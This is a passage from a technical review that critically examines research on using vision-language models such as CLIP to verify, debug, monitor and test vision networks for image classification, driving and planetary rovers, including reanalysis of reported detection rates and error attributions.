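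The missing information may still be recoverable. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, found that CLIP's image and text vectors each contain information about which property belongs to which object, but comparing the two loses it. Adding a linear layer improved the matching, and it would keep Con_spec's constraints linear, so the same solver could still check them. Expert labels can also help. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), labeling a small portion of a dataset made concept predictions substantially more accurate than supervision from a vision-language model alone. Labeling is less convenient than defining concepts by text, but an engineer could reserve it for the concepts that matter most to safety.

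### Concepts present and concepts used

A low violation does not imply that the network decides for the "right" reasons, though Mangal and colleagues take it as a sign of this. In the toy example's narrower box, *w*₁ is larger than *w*₂ everywhere, so wheels > ears holds regardless of what the head predicts. If we added a third number to the embedding that scores "road", and replaced the head with one that predicts "truck" whenever that number is high, the new head would ignore wheels and still satisfy the specification. A proof does rule out one kind of error, which is predicting "truck" at a point in the box where ears outscore wheels.

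*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a network represents from information that its later computations use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show the difference in a vision network that counts objects. They copied activations from the network's run on one image into its run on another and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the activations at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the count was harder to read, but replacing the activations changed the answer. The images were simple black shapes, so the experiment doesn't show how often this difference occurs in photographs.

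*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that controls a robot. Removing a selection of internal features aligned with concepts left the robot's success rate at 93%, while removing features selected for their correlation with the robot's movements lowered the rate by 14 percentage points.

One can test whether a network uses a concept by removing the concept and seeing whether the prediction changes. Canizales and colleagues use the same kind of affine map to move an embedding into CLIP's space, where they erase a concept. They then return the result to the network's own space with a second map and run the network's head on it. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction, and the smallest sets whose removal changes it.

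They applied the method to CLIP and two vision networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, using RIVAL10 and a dataset of satellite images. For most of the behaviors they studied, such as "correctly classified as a car", ten or fewer sets of concepts covered all the images. Gemini 3 Pro judged which concepts were relevant. The networks relied mostly on relevant concepts, but many of the sets mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. For images that CLIP correctly classified as ships, one of the most common sets contained boat, wreck, sea and sausage. A satisfied Con_spec specification does not provide this kind of evidence about the reasons for a network's output.

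However, the erasures are imperfect. In one check, Canizales and colleagues used images that showed wheels but no ears and measured "wheels" with a separately trained concept activation vector. Erasing "wheels" lowered the "wheels" score only from 0.92 to 0.79, while erasing "ears" lowered it to 0.84. A prediction that doesn't change after "wheels" is erased may therefore still depend on the remaining information about wheels.

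## Finding faults, monitoring and testing with concepts

A proof over a region of embeddings can fail because of points that no real image produces. Developers can avoid this problem by counting how often concept specifications hold on actual images. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used such counts to look for the causes of a network's errors and to catch errors as they occur. They analyzed a ResNet18 classifier trained on RIVAL10, using an affine map to CLIP and the 18 concepts from the 2024 work.

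### Semantic heatmaps

A semantic heatmap is a table with one row and one column for each concept. The cell in row "wheels" and column "ears" gives the share of images in a set for which wheels > ears holds. With 18 concepts, the table has 324 cells. To compare two sets, such as correctly classified and misclassified trucks, Hu and colleagues subtract one table from the other cell by cell. The heatmap of a single image consists of zeros and ones and records only the ranking of the image's concept scores.

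As in the 2024 work, the expected predicates mostly held for trucks, except for several involving "text". Another exception was metallic > tail.

### Encoder errors and head errors

When a network misclassifies an image, either the encoder produced a poor embedding or the head misclassified a good one. To tell which, Hu and colleagues first have CLIP label the image by its closest caption. If CLIP is wrong, they set the image aside. Otherwise they map ResNet18's embedding of the image into CLIP's space and label it the same way. If the two labels differ, they count an encoder error. If the labels agree, the embedding contained enough information to identify the class, so they count a head error. For one misclassified ship, CLIP's label was "ship" for the image but "frog" for the mapped embedding, so they count an encoder error. For another, both labels were "ship" but ResNet18 predicted "dog",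 so they count a head error.

ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, of which CLIP labeled 145 correctly. The test attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head. Labeling the mapped embedding amounts to comparing linear functions of the embedding, as ResNet18's own head does, so a different linear head would have classified the 84 images correctly.

To validate the test, Hu and colleagues damaged the network on purpose by giving random weights to a few neurons:

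| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3, treated as part of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual block 3, treated as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The test assigned most errors to the right part of the network, both when the damage was spread through the encoder and when it was confined to the head. But the damage was severe enough that the two networks misclassified about 95% of the images CLIP labels correctly. This check therefore does not show that the test can locate the subtler faults behind the original 163 errors. The result for the head was also almost guaranteed, because damage to the head leaves the embeddings unchanged.

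The 101 encoder errors in the damaged-head row suggest a weakness in the affine map. The encoder was intact, and at most 61 of these images can be among the original encoder errors. The undamaged network must have classified the other 40 or more correctly, so their embeddings were good enough for its head but gave the wrong label after mapping. Some of the original 61 errors attributed to the encoder may also come from the map.

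An attempt to locate damage more precisely failed. Residual block 3 is a group of layers inside the encoder, so damage there should produce mostly encoder errors, but 72% of the errors were head errors. Hu and colleagues then moved the boundary to put the block in the head, and the share of encoder errors fell from 28% to 10%. They see potential in that shift, but a developer who did not already know where the damage was would have blamed the head.

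Heatmaps are meant to explain why an error occurred. The test assigned 8 misclassified trucks to the encoder and 14 to the head. The average heatmap cell differed from that of correctly classified trucks by 0.115 for encoder errors and 0.077 for head errors. Hu and colleagues expected a larger difference for encoder errors because heatmaps describe the encoder's output. But chance variation is also about a third larger in a group of 8 than in a group of 14, which could account for much of the gap. The relevant predicates that changed most for encoder errors mainly involved "wheels" and "text", with differences of 0.25 to 0.45, where 0.25 corresponds to two of the eight images. A developer could follow up by collecting more trucks with visible wheels or lettering, but eight images are too few for a diagnosis.

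Hu and colleagues also studied adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to cause an error. One attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changed each color value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 and reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 0%. The test assigned 93.27% of these errors to the encoder. This is plausible because the head receives only the embedding, so an attack on the pixels must change the embedding to succeed. The heatmaps show that, for trucks, rectangular > horns and long > ears held almost as often as before the attack, while wheels > tail and most of the other relevant predicates did not.

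### Detecting errors at run time

The same heatmaps can also be used to detect attacked images. For each class, Hu and colleagues store one heatmap of unmodified images that the network correctly assigned to the class, and one of attacked images that it wrongly assigned to it. They set each cell to one if the predicate held for at least 60% of the images, and to zero otherwise. When the network assigns a new image to the class, the detector compares the image's heatmap with the two stored ones. Similarity is the number of cells that are one in both heatmaps, divided by the number that are one in at least one of them. The detector flags the image if its heatmap is more similar to the one for attacked images.

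They built the heatmaps from 75% of the test images and evaluated the detector on the rest:

| Attack | Attacked images flagged (%) | Unmodified images passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit on each color value | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| FAB | 68.3 | 95.0 |
| FGSM | 74.0 | 94.3 |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1 | 84.7 |
| PGD, limit on total change | 9.7 | 91.7 |

The low detection rate in the last row matters little, because ResNet18 still classified 96.3% of those images correctly. In the other rows, the detector missed from a quarter to more than a third of the attacked images, even though its stored heatmaps came from the same kinds of attack. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to preserve the concept comparisons, but the study did not test this.

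For ordinary misclassifications, the paper reports a detection accuracy of about 80%, but its results table doesn't support this. According to the total row, the detector caught 16.3% of misclassifications and passed 95.1% of correct classifications, which doesn't fit the rows for the ten classes. The detector caught at least 50% of the errors in every class, so the overall rate cannot be 16.3%. It passed only 7.7% of correct classifications for horses and similar animals and 42.7% for ships, and it exceeded 95.1% only for birds. The totals may come from a different calculation, such as one that uses the same pair of heatmaps for all classes, but the paper does not describe one.

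The class figures are also based on very few errors. A quarter of 163 is about 41, or an average of four per class, so the 80% reported for trucks may mean four out of five. Most alarms would be false whether the total row or the class rows are used. If the total row is right, the detector caught about 7 of the 41 errors and raised about 60 false alarms. If the unweighted averages of the class rows are closer to the truth, it caught about 30 errors and raised more than 300 false alarms.

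CLIP itself would be a much better monitor. It classifies 98.79% of the test images correctly, including 145 of the 163 that ResNet18 gets wrong. An alarm triggered whenever the two models disagree would therefore catch at least 89% of the errors, with false alarms on about 1% of the correctly classified images. Hu and colleagues raise this objection and reply that CLIP needs too much computing power at run time, whereas their detector needs only the affine map and the stored heatmaps. That is a good reason to avoid running CLIP's image encoder on a small onboard computer, but it doesn't show that heatmaps are the best use of the map. One could instead label the mapped embedding with CLIP's stored text vectors and compare that label with the network's own. This would have caught at least the 84 head errors, or 52% of all misclassifications, with a similar amount of computation.

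Any method based on CLIP also inherits its weaknesses. When Hu and colleagues changed the brightness of the images, CLIP's accuracy fell to 14.8%.

They do not compare their detector with simple measures of the network's confidence. *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026) makes this comparison for a related task, choosing the unlabeled images most likely to reveal faults. Its method records how often each concept appears in misclassified training images, and combines this with the network's confidence and the image's distance from training examples. With small labeling budgets, it found more distinct faults than five existing methods, closing 10% to 19% of the gap between the runner-up and perfect detection. This suggests that concepts are more useful as a supplement to confidence measures than as a replacement.

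Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also object that heatmaps work only with a short, fixed list of concepts. In *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* (2026), they extracted 72,582 concepts from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. A heatmap of all of them would have more than five billion cells.

### Monitoring driving rules over time

Hu and colleagues' detector judges each image separately, but many safety rules concern what happens over time. Toledo, Elbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Safety Properties for Autonomous Driving Systems with Vision-Language Models*, a paper Gopinath co-authored, check rules such as this one: if something is within 25 meters and the car is going at least 25 miles per hour at two consecutive time steps, the car must be braking at the second. In temporal logic, this becomes:

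G((near ∧ fast ∧ X(near ∧ fast)) → X braking)

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Software converts the formula into an automaton with three states. The automaton starts in a normal state and moves to a warning state when "near" and "fast" are both true. If both are true again at the next step and the car is not braking, it moves to a violation state and stays there. The car's own instruments supply its speed and acceleration, so the vision-language model only has to determine whether something is near.

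To train and test models for this, Toledo and colleagues built DriST, a collection of 209,590 scenes from three public driving datasets. It records whether vehicles, people and bicycles are to the left, in front or to the right, and which of three distance ranges, up to 60 meters, they are in. The team tested eight vision-language models, including LLaVA 1.5, which answers questions about images. Fine-tuning LLaVA on DriST raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.93.

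However, this result depended on boxes from the dataset's annotations, which a car on the road would not have. The researchers marked each object with its box and asked six yes-or-no questions about it. Without the boxes, the fine-tuned model's best F1 score was 0.74.

They then checked three rules of this form, with different distances and speeds, on 199 driving sequences containing more than 39,000 images. The monitors found 27 of the 34 violations and raised four false alarms in the 564 checks without a violation. But a mistake about distances could cause a false alarm only when the car exceeded the speed in the rule, which happened in just 27 of those 564 checks, so the relevant false alarm rate is 15%. In one missed violation, the model placed a vehicle about 40 meters away in the 40-to-60-meter range instead of the 25-to-40-meter range. Toledo and colleagues leave use in moving cars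 to future work, partly because the model takes a lot of computation to run.

### From an English requirement to a monitor

Someone has to write such formulas from English requirements, which are often ambiguous. Toledo and colleagues' English version of the rule refers to vehicles "ahead", which could mean vehicles in the car's own lane, but the formula counts anything nearby in the camera's view.

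REACT, which Mavridou and colleagues proposed in November 2025, is meant to expose such differences. A language model rewrites the requirement in several ways, using a restricted form of English in which each sentence has only one possible reading. REACT then shows the engineer example scenarios that satisfy some versions but not others. The engineer accepts or rejects each scenario until one version remains, and an existing tool such as FRET translates it into temporal logic. Other parts of REACT are intended to find conflicts between requirements and generate test cases.

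SemaLens, the companion set of tools, checks the formula on images. In the paper's example, an experimental NASA rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The formula contains two conditions, "on path" and "cone encounter". For each image, CLIP compares the image with a caption for each condition, and the condition counts as true if the similarity is above 0.4. On the sequence shown, the monitor reported the requirement as satisfied from the third image onward.

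This sequence is the only demonstration. Mavridou and colleagues call their work a "research idea paper" and give no rates of missed violations or false alarms. Their stated aims include generating test images from requirements and measuring how well a set of images covers the intended operating conditions.

The fixed threshold is a weak point that Con_spec avoids by comparing concepts with each other. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP's scores for images of the same class with and without a given part. For birds, the average score was 15.58 with the part and 15.61 without it, so no threshold could have reliably separated the two groups. A traffic cone may be easier to recognize than a part of a bird, but that needs testing. The bird scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. If so, typical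 cosines are below 0.2 and a threshold of 0.4 would almost never be reached, unless SemaLens scales its similarities differently. The paper does not explain the scale.

Under the example requirement, a monitor can confirm success but cannot report failure until the sequence ends, because a running rover may still reach the cone. Detecting a stuck rover in time would require adding a deadline to the requirement.

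Other groups have tried different ways to connect images to temporal logic. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) replaces captions with example images and treats a condition as true when the current embedding is close enough to the examples' embeddings. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026) calibrate their monitor on data to obtain statistical guarantees, which SemaLens does not offer.

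### Testing with edited images

A monitor can only find failures in situations that the camera records. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2026), including Gopinath, create new situations by editing images. Their method, SeFaR, starts from a requirement with a precondition about the image and a postcondition about the network's output. For example, the car must not accelerate while a vehicle of any color is in its lane less than 10 meters ahead.

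Let *x* be an image and *x*′ the same image after a change to a feature that is irrelevant to the precondition. The network *N* is robust to that feature if, for every such pair,

(pre(*x*) ⇒ post(*N*(*x*))) ⇒ (pre(*x*′) ⇒ post(*N*(*x*′))).

If the network meets the requirement on the original image, it must also meet it on the edited one. Local robustness allows only tiny changes to pixels, whereas here a red car may become a green truck. The output may change too, as long as it still meets the requirement.

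An engineer first arranges the irrelevant features in trees, from general to specific. "Vehicle in front" might branch into "color" and "type", and "color" into "green" and "blue". SeFaR then repeats three steps:

1. An image-editing model changes one feature and is instructed to leave the rest of the scene alone.
2. The network under test processes the edited images, and SeFaR keeps those that violate the postcondition.
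3. A vision-language model describes how each failing image differs from its original, and SeFaR groups similar descriptions to choose features for the next round.

The third step can reveal features that the engineer did not list, such as the color teal. The next round matters because a change that is common among failures may not have caused them. In one analysis, descriptions of a change to blue covered 69% of the image pairs, but when SeFaR changed only the color to blue, the network failed on 11.3% of the images.

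Mozumder and colleagues tested a driving network trained in a simulator, an object detector for a NASA rover, and a network that finds large rocks in images from Mars. For each requirement, they started with 100 images on which the network behaved correctly and edited each one ten times per feature. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. This average excludes any pairing of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round, including background changes for four of the driving requirements, so it overstates how often the networks failed overall.

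In the example with a vehicle in front, making the vehicle green caused failures in 39.7% of tests, and turning it into a truck caused failures in 10.5%. Doing both caused failures in 25.5%, fewer than changing the color alone. General changes to the background had much larger effects, causing failures in 90.3% of tests when the car was in the leftmost lane and therefore had to avoid steering left. Changing only the lighting in that case caused failures in 29.1%. In the Mars tests, dust storms caused failures in 2.4% of tests, while strong winds and sun glare caused none.

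A failure counts only if the edited image still meets the precondition. Classifiers and a question-answering model judged that 93.4% of the edited images did, with 91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the NASA rover and 99.7% for Mars. The driving classifiers are only 94.5% accurate, so some of the images they rejected may have been valid. Even if every rejected image was invalid, that would not explain the largest failure rates. The car must accelerate when the light is green and the lane is clear, but 63.7% of the tests of this rule with edited backgrounds failed. The classifier rejected only 15.7% of those images, so at least 48% both passed its check and made the network fail.

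But that check may not be enough for this requirement. Mozumder and colleagues note that the green light is not always clearly visible even in the original images. A network that fails to accelerate in such a scene may lack the information it needs, and may have answered correctly on the original image by luck.

The editing model may also change the general look of an image, which could confuse a network trained on simulator graphics. Four driving requirements had no background failures, which suggests that editing alone does not always cause errors. A control in which the editing model redraws each scene without changing its content would measure the effect directly, but the evaluation does not include one. Mozumder and colleagues acknowledge that SeFaR depends on the quality of the models it uses and that they chose features they considered uncontroversial. They propose a broader study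 with features chosen by domain experts.
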